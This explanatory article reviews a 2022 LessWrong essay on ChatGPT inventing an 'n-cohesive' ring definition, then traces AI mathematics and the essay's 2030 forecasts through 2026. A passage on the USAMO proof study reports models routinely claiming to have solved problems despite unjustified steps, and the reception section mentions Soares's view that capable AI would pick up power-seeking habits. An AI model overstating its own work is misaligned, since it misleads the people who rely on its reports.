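# "Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math": a 2022 post on language models as mathematicians, and what has happened since

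## What did the author ask ChatGPT to do, and what did it produce?

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* is an essay about whether a language model, a computer program trained to predict text, can contribute ideas to mathematics. A mathematician using the name cohenmacaulay posted it in December 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where members often write about artificial intelligence and its risks. The only background the author states is in commutative ring theory, a branch of algebra in which Cohen–Macaulay rings are a standard object of study.

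Most of the essay is based on one long conversation with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released to the public for free a few weeks earlier. ChatGPT was already notorious for being bad at simple arithmetic, but the author wanted to know whether such a program could come up with a new mathematical idea. The author asked for a definition that was unpublished, logically sound, and not completely trivial: "An object someone could imagine caring about." The author did not ask it to prove a theorem. Based on the conversation, the author also made three forecasts about AI and mathematics up to 2030.

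When a commenter recommended a different OpenAI model, davinci-003, cohenmacaulay replied that they had picked ChatGPT only because it was the easiest model for a non-expert to open and start using (*All of cohenmacaulay's Comments + Replies*).

### The algebra behind the definition

A ring is a set whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply by familiar rules. It is commutative if the order of multiplication does not matter. The integers, written Z, are a commutative ring. The numbers 0 to 7 also form a commutative ring if one replaces each result with its remainder after division by 8. In that ring, 5 + 6 = 3, because 11 leaves remainder 3, and 3 × 5 = 7.

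The second ring is built from the first using an ideal. An ideal is a set of elements that is closed under addition and subtraction, and in which multiplying a member by any element of the ring always gives a member of the set. The multiples of 8, written (8), are an ideal of Z. Treating two integers as equal whenever they differ by a multiple of 8 reduces the integers to the eight possible remainders, which form the quotient ring Z/(8), or Z/8 for short.

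The definition uses a ring's characteristic and its number of units. The characteristic is how many 1s one has to add together to get 0, which is 8 in Z/8. A unit is an element with a multiplicative inverse, meaning an element that multiplies with it to give 1. In Z/8 the units are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each is its own inverse, since 1, 9, 25 and 49 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 8. Even remainders have no inverse, because an even number times anything is even. The units form the unit group, which the author calls the multiplicative group, and in Z/8 it has 4 elements.

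ChatGPT's definition relates these two numbers. Let n be a positive integer. A commutative ring is n-cohesive if, for every prime p that divides its characteristic, pⁿ divides the size of its unit group. An ideal is n-cohesive if its quotient ring is n-cohesive.

Z/8 is a simple example. Its characteristic is 8, whose only prime factor is 2, and it has 4 = 2² units, so Z/8 is 2-cohesive and (8) is a 2-cohesive ideal of Z. Z/8 is not 3-cohesive, because 2³ does not divide 4. The same reasoning works for every prime power pᵏ. The units modulo pᵏ are the remainders that are not multiples of p, and there are pᵏ⁻¹ × (p − 1) of them. Since p does not divide p − 1, the highest power of p that divides this number is pᵏ⁻¹. So Z/pᵏ is n-cohesive exactly when n is at most k − 1. This rule makes most of the examples in the conversation easy to check.

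The definition makes sense only when the unit group is finite, and ChatGPT did not state that restriction. The omission doesn't matter for quotients of Z, because their unit groups are all finite.

### From familiar ideas to a "fictional" one

The author flattered ChatGPT about its talent for mathematical research, because users had found that flattery could change its answers, and then asked for something new. ChatGPT first replied with the definition of zero-divisors, a concept taught in any introductory course. These are nonzero elements that give 0 when multiplied by some nonzero element. ChatGPT also falsely claimed that the zero-divisors of a ring form an ideal. Z/6 is a counterexample, since 2 and 3 are zero-divisors (2 × 3 = 0) but their sum, 5, is a unit.

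In further attempts, ChatGPT again presented textbook material as original work, sometimes adding small errors. For example, it offered the I-adic completion, a well-established construction in ring theory.

The pattern broke when the author changed one word and asked for "fictional" concepts, and ChatGPT produced the definition above. The author found this funny because the word makes no difference in pure mathematics, where a consistent fictional definition is simply a definition. The word "fictional" probably steered ChatGPT away from text resembling a textbook, though a single conversation cannot establish that.

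The reply needed some editing. ChatGPT followed its definition with a restatement, beginning "in other words", that was not logically equivalent. The author let this go because the later examples relied on the original wording. ChatGPT also named the property "n-smooth", a term number theorists already use for a whole number with no prime factor above n, which has nothing to do with unit groups. The author asked for another name and got "n-cohesive".

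### The example modulo 32

A definition is of little use if nothing satisfies it, or only trivial things do, so the author next asked for an example. ChatGPT's first try, Z/32, was a good choice. Since 32 = 2⁵, the rule for prime powers shows that this ring is 4-cohesive. Its units are the 16 odd remainders from 1 to 31, and 16 is 2⁴.

Getting ChatGPT to that conclusion took several rounds. It first said that the unit group had 32 elements, as if every remainder had an inverse, and concluded that 2⁵ divides the size of the group. The author explained the mistake without supplying the answer. ChatGPT then listed all 16 units correctly, but still claimed that 2⁵ divides the size of the group. The author calls such errors "sticky" because the conclusion remains after the false premise behind it has been corrected. When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT conceded that 2⁵ does not divide 16, but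 then wrongly claimed that no power of 2 above 2² does. It reached 2⁴ only after more help.

It is unclear how much credit ChatGPT deserves for this. It chose the ring and, once prompted, listed the units correctly. But the author knew the right answer throughout, objected to each wrong one, and stopped when the right one appeared. Someone who couldn't already work out the answer could not have told which of ChatGPT's three answers about powers of 2 to accept.

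### Trouble with ideals

A ring theorist can get from here to an n-cohesive ideal immediately. If Z/32 is a 4-cohesive ring, then (32) is by definition a 4-cohesive ideal of Z. The author wanted ChatGPT to make that step, but it did not. The exchange was repetitive for so long that the author kept screenshots of only part of it.

In one early attempt, ChatGPT misidentified the quotient ring. It correctly found the 8 units of the wrong ring but drew a false conclusion from them. After a prompt, it found the right quotient ring and its units, and reported that the ideal was not n-cohesive for any n, which left the author without an example.

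The author then asked specifically for an ideal of Z. ChatGPT chose the ideal generated by 2 and 3, which it treated as (6). It correctly found that Z/6 has 2 units, 1 and 5, and said the ideal was cohesive because 2 divides 2. But (6) is not cohesive, because Z/6 has characteristic 6, so the definition must also hold for the prime 3, which does not divide 2. The ideal generated by 2 and 3 is also not (6), since it contains 3 − 2 = 1 and hence every integer. ChatGPT kept trying to find a single generator for it using fractions, which are not available in Z. The author eventually got it to compute the greatest common divisor, but it then went straight back to fractions.

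The wording of one request led ChatGPT to point out that n-cohesive ideals were fictional, and it gave an example only after the author told it that fictional examples would do.

ChatGPT had the most trouble when the author asked for an example built on the prime 3. It chose 27. The units of the ring Z/27 are the 18 remainders that are not multiples of 3, but ChatGPT repeatedly tried to build the unit group by adding 9s. The author asked for the integers that share no factor with 27, which are the same 18 numbers, and ChatGPT listed them correctly but never connected them to the unit group.

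ChatGPT then switched to 81, despite instructions to stay with 27. It listed the 27 units that leave remainder 1 on division by 3 (1, 4, 7, and so on) and omitted the other half, which leave remainder 2. It gave the number of elements in its list as 32, wrote that 32 is divisible by 3⁵, which is 243, and concluded that the ring is 2-cohesive.

ChatGPT's conclusion is true, but nothing in its argument supports it. Z/81 has 54 units, and 54 is 2 × 3³, so the ring is 3-cohesive and therefore also 2-cohesive. The author suspected that the earlier work with 32 had left the program stuck on powers of 2, and that the 5 in 3⁵ was carried over from 2⁵, but admitted that this explanation probably treated the program too much like a person.

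The best ideal the author could get from ChatGPT was (8), with a sound argument that it is 2-cohesive. Even this required a charitable reading, because ChatGPT had written the ideal as the one generated by 2 and 8. Taken literally, that ideal is (2), since 8 is a multiple of 2. It is not n-cohesive for any n, because its quotient Z/2 has only one unit and no power of 2 greater than 1 divides 1.

By the author's account, the 4-cohesive ring took "only mild handholding", while the 2-cohesive ideal took cherry-picking, forgiveness of errors and a good deal more help. ChatGPT contributed most to the definition, although a human rejected the earlier candidates, found the wording that worked, and recognized the reply worth keeping. Because this was a single conversation, it doesn't show how often the same request would produce anything usable.

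### Was the concept new?

"Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math" says that n-cohesive rings do not appear in the literature, "to the best of my knowledge", and asks number theorists in a footnote to correct this if it is wrong. One commenter was ready to bet at even odds that somebody had already thought of the concept. cohenmacaulay replied with several reasons to doubt that anyone had.

ChatGPT invented the name on request, so it could not have come from an existing theory. The earlier name, "n-smooth", is an existing term in number theory, but its meaning there is unrelated. The main meaning of "smooth" in algebra is also unrelated, since it has nothing to do with which power of a prime divides something. ChatGPT therefore did not copy a label along with its definition, though the same idea could already exist under a different label.

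The author's other reasons are stronger because they concern the content. Ring theorists study conditions that link a prime to the characteristic, but nearly always when the characteristic is itself prime, so a condition on rings of composite characteristic is unusual. The definition is stranger still because it requires the same power n for every prime involved, even when those primes divide the characteristic a different number of times. To someone who knew the field, it did not resemble anything people work on. The author called the ability to recognize this an "originality" radar and trusted it only within a narrow area of ring theory.

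Another argument was that n-cohesive ideals seemed hard to classify. The number of units in Z/m is Euler's totient function φ(m), which counts the remainders that share no factor with m. It is the product of pᵏ⁻¹ × (p − 1) over the prime powers pᵏ in the factorization of m. For example, 18 = 2 × 3², so Z/18 has 6 units. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, so Z/18 is 1-cohesive, but the necessary factor of 2 comes from 3 − 1 and not from the 2 in 18. Deciding which m are n-cohesive therefore requires knowing when one prime factor of m divides p − 1 for another prime factor p, which is often hard to determine. The author was not sure of being able to classify even the 5-cohesive ideals of Z, and did not recall anyone trying.

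That last argument is also some reason to doubt the definition's novelty, however. For quotients of Z, the definition reduces to a statement about the prime factors of m and φ(m), and number theorists have studied φ since the eighteenth century. If an equivalent condition exists, it could well be in their literature, outside the area where the author could reliably judge originality. The case for novelty rests on one specialist's informed and reasonable judgement, but the author did not report a systematic search.

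### Reception

LessWrong holds an annual review in which members vote on which older posts have held up. Members spent two weeks nominating posts from 2022 and a month writing reviews before the vote opened in mid-January, according to *Vote in the LessWrong Review*. The results came out in February 2024. Of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, 168 reached the final vote, and 161 of those finished with a net positive score. *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* came 143rd (listed as number 142 in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which counts from 0), outside the top 50 that the site singled out for celebration.

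Reaching the vote put the post in the top few percent of the year's posts, but qualifying took only two preliminary votes and at least one review. The review appears to be a short comment beneath the post. Its writer thought it was still too early to tell whether the author was right, but called the question a crux, meaning a point on which a larger disagreement depends, and added that the mathematician Terence Tao seemed to be getting some use out of the latest models.

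Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, also links to the post in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that an AI able to do important safety research would almost inevitably pick up dangerous habits, such as gaining power and keeping options open, because these are useful for almost any goal. Karnofsky thought this much less likely, and proposed an observation that should shift Soares's view: an AI becoming, in some sense, the top contributor to a respectable safety paper while still "basically silly in many important ways". The link apparently sits in a parenthesis that offers a rough comparison for what "top contributor" might mean. If so, Karnofsky was using the ChatGPT conversation as a model of how the work might be divided, with the machine supplying the central idea and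 a person steering it and catching the mistakes. But the safety paper would have to meet a much higher standard, showing real progress on a hard problem without looking like the product of "a weird trick".

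## Do mistakes in arithmetic show that a model cannot do mathematics?

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* argues that mistakes in arithmetic don't show that a model cannot do mathematics, but it accepts that simple word problems are a real test. A program can produce text that looks right by only imitating the style of a worked solution, but to solve new problems consistently, it probably needs some crude internal model of the situation each one describes.

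ChatGPT failed this test. The best-known example at the time was a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. ChatGPT often priced the ball at $0.10, which makes the total $1.20. The right answer is $0.05. The author also made up a problem about Jane, who buys 17 apples and sells 5 to Johnny. He eats 3 and gives the rest back, and Jane loses half on the way home. She has 12 apples after the sale and 14 after Johnny returns 2, so she gets home with 7. ChatGPT answered 1. (The original wording, "half of that quantity", could also mean half of the 2 returned apples. That would leave 13, which is still not 1.)

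### Mathematics in ordinary language

The author's case for "promising at math" is based on how mathematicians work. The author favors the formalist view that mathematics is ultimately a game of manipulating strings of symbols, starting from a fixed list of axioms such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. But almost nobody works at that level. In the phrase "Let R be a ring", the noun "ring" stands for a long string of symbols, and mathematicians learn to think about a ring much as they think about a tree or a rock.

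They also learn how strongly one concept suggests another. A domain is a commutative ring in which two nonzero elements never multiply to 0, and a field is a commutative ring in which every nonzero element has an inverse. Every field is a domain, but some domains, such as the integers, are not fields. Students meet the two words together, so at first they may link domain to field with a strength of perhaps 0.7. With experience that link falls to 0.1 or lower, while the link from field to domain rises almost to certainty.

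The author speculated that a language model could learn this web of links from text. The model could then say interesting and often true things about rings without being able to trace them back to the axioms or work out the price of a ball.

It would also produce false statements that sound right. The post's example is "An excellent Cohen-Macaulay domain is normal", which sounds right because these words all describe well-behaved rings and often appear together. The ring of the cuspidal cubic, the curve y² = x³, is a counterexample. It consists of polynomials in x and y, with y² treated as equal to x³. Substituting x = t² and y = t³ turns these into the polynomials in t that have no t term, such as 4 + t² − t⁵. This ring is a domain because it sits inside the ordinary polynomials in t. It is excellent because it is finitely generated over a field, and Cohen–Macaulay because a single equation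 in the plane defines the curve.

A domain is normal if it contains every fraction of its elements that is a root of a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 and coefficients in the domain. The fraction y/x is a root of z² − x, because its square is y²/x² = x³/x² = x. But y/x equals t, which the ring does not contain, so the ring is not normal.

The false sentence is close to a true one. A theorem called Serre's criterion gives two conditions that together make a ring like this normal, and every Cohen–Macaulay ring meets one of them. On a curve, the other condition rules out sharp points and crossings, and y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin. You can't tell that this condition is missing just from knowing which words usually go together.

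The author's argument therefore shows only that a model could fail at arithmetic and still have useful ideas, not how many of those ideas would be true.

### Was the problem logic, or the choice of ChatGPT?

A commenter called gjm thought "bad at arithmetic" was too kind, because ChatGPT was also bad at logic. gjm had asked it for two non-isomorphic groups of order 5, meaning two groups with 5 elements and different structures. None exist, because every group with a prime number of elements is cyclic. ChatGPT offered the cyclic group of order 5 and the dihedral group D₅, which it described as having 10 elements, and explained that the two were not isomorphic because their orders differed. When gjm objected, it apologized and made the same kind of mistake again. After about four rounds, gjm asked whether it was sure that an example existed, and it insisted that one did.

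The author agreed and described a pattern similar to the "sticky" errors in the ring-theory conversation. ChatGPT gives an argument that P, Q and R imply S. When the user shows that P is false, it gives an argument that not-P, Q and R imply S. When challenged again, it gives an argument that Q and R alone imply S. The author did not expect such models to become good theorem-provers or logicians "without significant changes".

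The author answered gjm's objection by giving up any claim about proofs. By "promising", the author had meant only that a larger model of the same basic kind, perhaps with more mathematics in its training data, might be good at linking concepts. A mathematician could ask it where Gorenstein rings come up in combinatorics and get some interesting leads, mixed with nonsense and invented references.

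Gwern, the commenter who had recommended davinci-003, objected to the choice of ChatGPT. Other language models had already done well on much harder problems when they wrote out their reasoning. Gwern advised sampling about 20 answers and looking at the best, on the principle that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, but not the absence".

There was good evidence in 2022 that one conversation can badly understate what a model is able to do. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, described Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical web pages and papers. On MATH, a set of school and competition problems, the largest version got 33.6% right with one answer per problem and 50.3% when the most common of 64 answers was used. The previous published best was 6.9%. A smaller version got 27.6% with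 one answer, but for 84.5% of the problems at least one of its 256 answers was right. Some of those were right by luck, and the researchers put the true figure above 68%. Finding a right answer among the 256 still takes a person or program that can recognize it.

Later tests of bat-and-ball problems partly support Gwern too. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a study later extended to GPT-4, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new versions of the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Davinci-003, the model Gwern recommended, got 5% right, compared with 38% for people, 59% for ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and 96% for GPT-4. But after about 30 solved examples, davinci-003's score on the bat-and-ball type rose from 0% to about 78%.

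The same result weakens the author's original test. On another puzzle type, davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, and a model can solve those puzzles by repeating a number from the question. A right answer to a familiar kind of puzzle is therefore weak evidence of an internal model of the story.

### Does poor arithmetic limit mathematical ability?

Minerva is some evidence that a model can do mathematics, at least up to a point, despite making mistakes in arithmetic. The Minerva model that solved half of the problems in MATH got just over 80% of 10-digit additions right and just over 20% of 18-digit ones. When Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that a small Minerva got wrong and a larger one got right, they attributed 82 of the errors to faulty reasoning and 70 to faulty calculation. Arithmetic was a major source of error, but perfect arithmetic would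 not have prevented most of these errors.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) made a weak model's arithmetic exact by training Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to do column arithmetic one step at a time. A version trained for conversation could pause and run exact calculations when it needed them. It solved 49.1% of 1,069 grade-school word problems, compared with 54.9% for the original model. It did worse both when it used the exact arithmetic and when it answered directly, so the extra training had apparently damaged its reasoning, and exact arithmetic did not make up for the damage.

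Arithmetic still matters when an argument depends on a long calculation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses a formula in which a calculation of N steps is correct with probability (1 − p)ᴺ if each step fails independently with probability p. At a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step calculation is correct only about 37% of the time. A long proof has the same weakness if nobody checks its steps. The claim that arithmetic errors don't limit mathematical ability therefore holds best for suggesting ideas, which is what the author used it for.

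### How quickly did the arithmetic improve?

The author expected arithmetic errors to be fixed "in the fairly near future". This happened within months for bat-and-ball puzzles, with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but it took longer for long multiplication.

Multiplication is hard for a model answering directly, partly because it has to produce the first digit of the product before it has written down any intermediate results. In the product of two 4-digit numbers, the thousands digit alone depends on four digit products and on carries from the columns to the right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared a model trained in the standard way, which failed at 4-digit multiplication, with one trained by a method called implicit chain of thought, which succeeded. Only the successful model had learned how distant digits affect one another.

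Models that answer directly also seem to calculate in an unusual way. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarizes earlier work which found that models represent numbers partly as combinations of waves. Slow waves give the rough size of an answer, and fast ones give remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. In long additions, noise can cause a mistake in carrying, which leaves a digit off by one.

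Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, with factors of up to 4 digits and no room to write out steps. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so it may be specific to the Qwen family.

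Much larger models also struggled in some tests published in 2026. Balter and colleagues found that accuracy often approached zero once problems became harder than about 5-digit by 5-digit multiplication. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models tested stayed above 50% accuracy up to 8-digit multiplication, but every model failed at 15 digits.

By October 2026 the best models could do far more. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 100 sums and 120 products, apparently without a calculator or code. The large models could reason at length before answering. These are some of the results:

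| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 2 to 20 digits (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without written working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

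The leading models are now very reliable at any arithmetic a person would do by hand, but their remaining mistakes are hard to spot. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never reached a length limit, and their wrong answers looked just like their right ones.

A model that uses a calculator or code gets exact arithmetic, but it can still translate a problem into the wrong calculation. Mohsenvand's conversational model set up about 7% of unfamiliar word problems incorrectly, and exact arithmetic does not correct these errors.

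### Written working and rewards

The simplest method that reduced these errors is to have the model write out its working. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each based on all the text so far, so it can use its own text as scratch paper. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to their puzzles, davinci-003 went from 5% to 28% correct. In 2023, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, used step-by-step rules to guide GPT-4 through arithmetic. It also noted that putting spaces between digits helps, because a single token can otherwise contain several digits.

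Writing out the working explains only part of the improvement. When Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski told GPT-4 to answer without explaining, it still got 88% of the puzzles right. They suggested that it might have seen many similar puzzles in training. Writing out the working can also lower the score of a weak enough model. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems without working and 3 with it, because it kept writing until it reached the length limit.

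A model can also make mistakes in its working. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It found the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, it wrote the correct total, 4,898.

Reinforcement learning is especially useful in mathematics because a program can check many answers. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one of its models' scores from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Models trained largely in this way to work at length before replying are called reasoning models.

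### Did subtler errors appear?

The author also predicted that fixing the arithmetic would reveal "more subtle reasoning errors". Minerva had already made some. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the working behind correct answers from the middle-sized model and found it faulty or incomplete in about 8% of cases overall and 30% at the hardest level. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce those bad arguments along with the good ones.

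The problem became much clearer when researchers graded whole proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with experienced human judges marking the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points. The others, including DeepSeek's R1, each earned less than 5%, although several of these models did well in competitions that ask only for a number. Most models handled the algebra and arithmetic well. They lost points for unjustified steps and for treating crucial parts of a proof as obvious, but routinely claimed to have solved the problem.

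This is close to what the author predicted. But gjm had found serious logical errors in 2022, so bad arithmetic was not simply hiding them. These errors became easier to isolate as arithmetic improved, although better style also made them harder to notice.

The models also improved quickly. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Bolton and colleagues mention that by the autumn of 2026, language models had contributed to research on problems as difficult as Navier–Stokes.

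### Checking every step

gjm had also sketched a way to build a theorem-prover around an unreliable language model. It had four parts:

- a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof
- a language model to translate ordinary mathematical statements into that formal language
- a language model to propose the next step, often wrongly
- if necessary, a conventional search program to try many proposals and keep those that the checker accepts

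gjm thought that modest improvements to the models might be enough to make this work, but worried that the language model would not know what the proving parts were doing.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, closely resembles the system gjm imagined. A neural network proposes steps, a search program explores them, and Lean checks them. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on. But AlphaProof proposes its steps directly in Lean, whereas gjm imagined translating each one from ordinary language. It is also given what remains to be proved after every step, which partly addresses gjm's worry. The largest addition is reinforcement learning, which trains AlphaProof on each proof that Lean accepts.

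At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem, so the translation still needs checking.

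The systems that reached gold-medal level a year later used little of gjm's design. They wrote ordinary prose, with no formal checker to reject a bad step, and relied on long reasoning and many parallel attempts. This approach works even where nobody has put the necessary concepts into Lean, but a person or another model has to find any mistakes.

It is therefore hard to say whether the author's doubt about theorem-proving was right. These systems are still language models that produce text one token at a time, but they have been trained for months on rewards for correct reasoning, which seems like a significant change from the ChatGPT of 2022.

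## How have the post's three forecasts for 2030 fared?

By December 2026, language models had proved theorems far harder than the author expected. The forecasts are still difficult to score because each requires publication in "a pure mathematics journal of reasonable quality" by 2030, and many of the best-known AI results have appeared elsewhere.

| Forecast | What must happen, besides publication | Probability | Status in December 2026 |
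|---|---|---|---|
| Topic forecast | An AI chooses a paper's topic and suggests at least some examples and theorems, possibly after much human selection. People write most of the proofs, possibly with some closely guided AI help. | 95% | Unclear: older programs may have met it before 2022 |
| Proof forecast | An AI writes most of a correct proof, and people make at most minor edits and corrections. | 30% | Unclear: journals have accepted papers based on AI proofs, but people rewrote the proofs |
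| Whole-paper forecast | An AI chooses the topic and writes all of a correct, original paper. | Under 1% | Not yet met |

The author thought an AI-written proof was much more likely by 2040. They had no good sense of when a wholly AI-written paper would appear, but expected it to change mathematics seriously.

### What the numbers imply

A correct mathematics paper written entirely by an AI would almost certainly contain a correct AI-written proof, so if the whole-paper forecast comes true, the proof forecast does too. The author therefore gave a wholly AI-written paper less than 1 chance in 30 (1% divided by 30%) even if journals were publishing AI proofs.

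The author gave the topic forecast a 95% chance and the proof forecast a 30% chance. These add up to 125%, so the author must have given both coming true a chance of between 25% and 30%. That leaves a 65% to 70% chance that AI-chosen topics would reach journals but AI-written proofs would not, which was the outcome the author thought most likely. So far, nearly the reverse has happened, with people choosing the problems and AI proving the theorems.

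### The results of 2025 and 2026

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who produced the argument | Who or what checked it | Known journal acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | Competition organizers | Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems | Human graders | Not applicable |
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 | An internal OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians | None |
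| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | A long-standing human conjecture | Claude Fable 5, used by Levent Alpöge | Direct calculation | None |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September 2026 | A Millennium Prize problem | OpenAI agents | A computer proof checker | None |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force, November 2026 | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the same problem | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy AI help | A computer proof checker | None |
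| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge took up a problem from 1859 | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | None |

The Olympiad problems had known answers, so solving them produced nothing to publish. But the results led more mathematicians to try language models on open questions, as Quanta Magazine reported in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method invented by Yurii Nesterov always converges, a question that had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs. He saved the correct parts and fed them back until, after several days, he had a complete argument. Ryu thought a top optimization journal could publish the result, but he had contributed much more than minor editing.

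The unit distance result needed much less help. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer after a straightforward query, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The magazine judged the result worthy of a top mathematics journal even if people had found it without AI. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

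In July, Fortune (2026) reported the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output, but it is much harder to find. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

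The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's September proof showed that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in November that they can without one. Credit for the September result is in dispute. Live Science reported Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

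The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

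A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

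The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but a journal would have nothing readable to print. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Have journals published AI-written proofs?

The best evidence for the proof forecast comes from Axiom Math, a startup whose program, AxiomProver, translates a problem into Lean and tries to prove it. In May 2026, Axios reported in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* that five leading journals had accepted articles based on AxiomProver's proofs. The count came from the company, and Axios did not name the journals.

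*Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) is one likely example, since Axiom Math's web page about the paper, *Primes*, has a "Journal" link beside the preprint link. Ernst Kummer introduced regular primes while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, and the paper shows that almost all primes satisfy a weaker version of the condition that defines them. AxiomProver received the main theorem in ordinary language and proved it in Lean without human help.

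But readers of the paper do not see AxiomProver's proof. The human authors had to work through the Lean code, reconstruct the ideas behind it and write a new explanation. People also wrote the text of *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) and *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) without AI, although AxiomProver supplied the key reformulation and proof strategy for the second.

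Chen, Ono and Zhang (2026), in *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, worked on ten conjectures by four other mathematicians. They proved six of them, and AxiomProver produced Lean proofs of the same six. AxiomProver also found that another conjecture was false as printed. That conjecture claimed that certain lists of numbers are log-concave, meaning that the square of each number is at least the product of its two neighbors. One of the lists contains the consecutive numbers 18, 18 and 20, which break this rule because 18² = 324 is less than 18 × 20 = 360. An appendix documents the AI proofs, and Chen, Ono and Zhang write that mathematicians with no interest in automated proving can ignore it.

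Whether any of this meets the proof forecast depends on what counts as writing a proof. AxiomProver found complete arguments, and journals accepted papers based on them. But people wrote the proofs in those papers, and rewriting a proof from scratch is much more than "minor human editing". On a strict reading of the author's words, the forecast has not yet been met.

The quality of the journals is also uncertain. The news aggregator traeai reports that a Romanian journal, *Annals of Acad. Rom. Sci.*, accepted *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, but this is weak evidence and covers only one of the five. The problems also vary in importance. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Thomas Browning pointed out that the paper containing Fel's conjecture had only six citations, five from Fel and one from Axiom. Axiom Math (2026) chose that conjecture partly because its staff expected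 a proof to be feasible in Lean.

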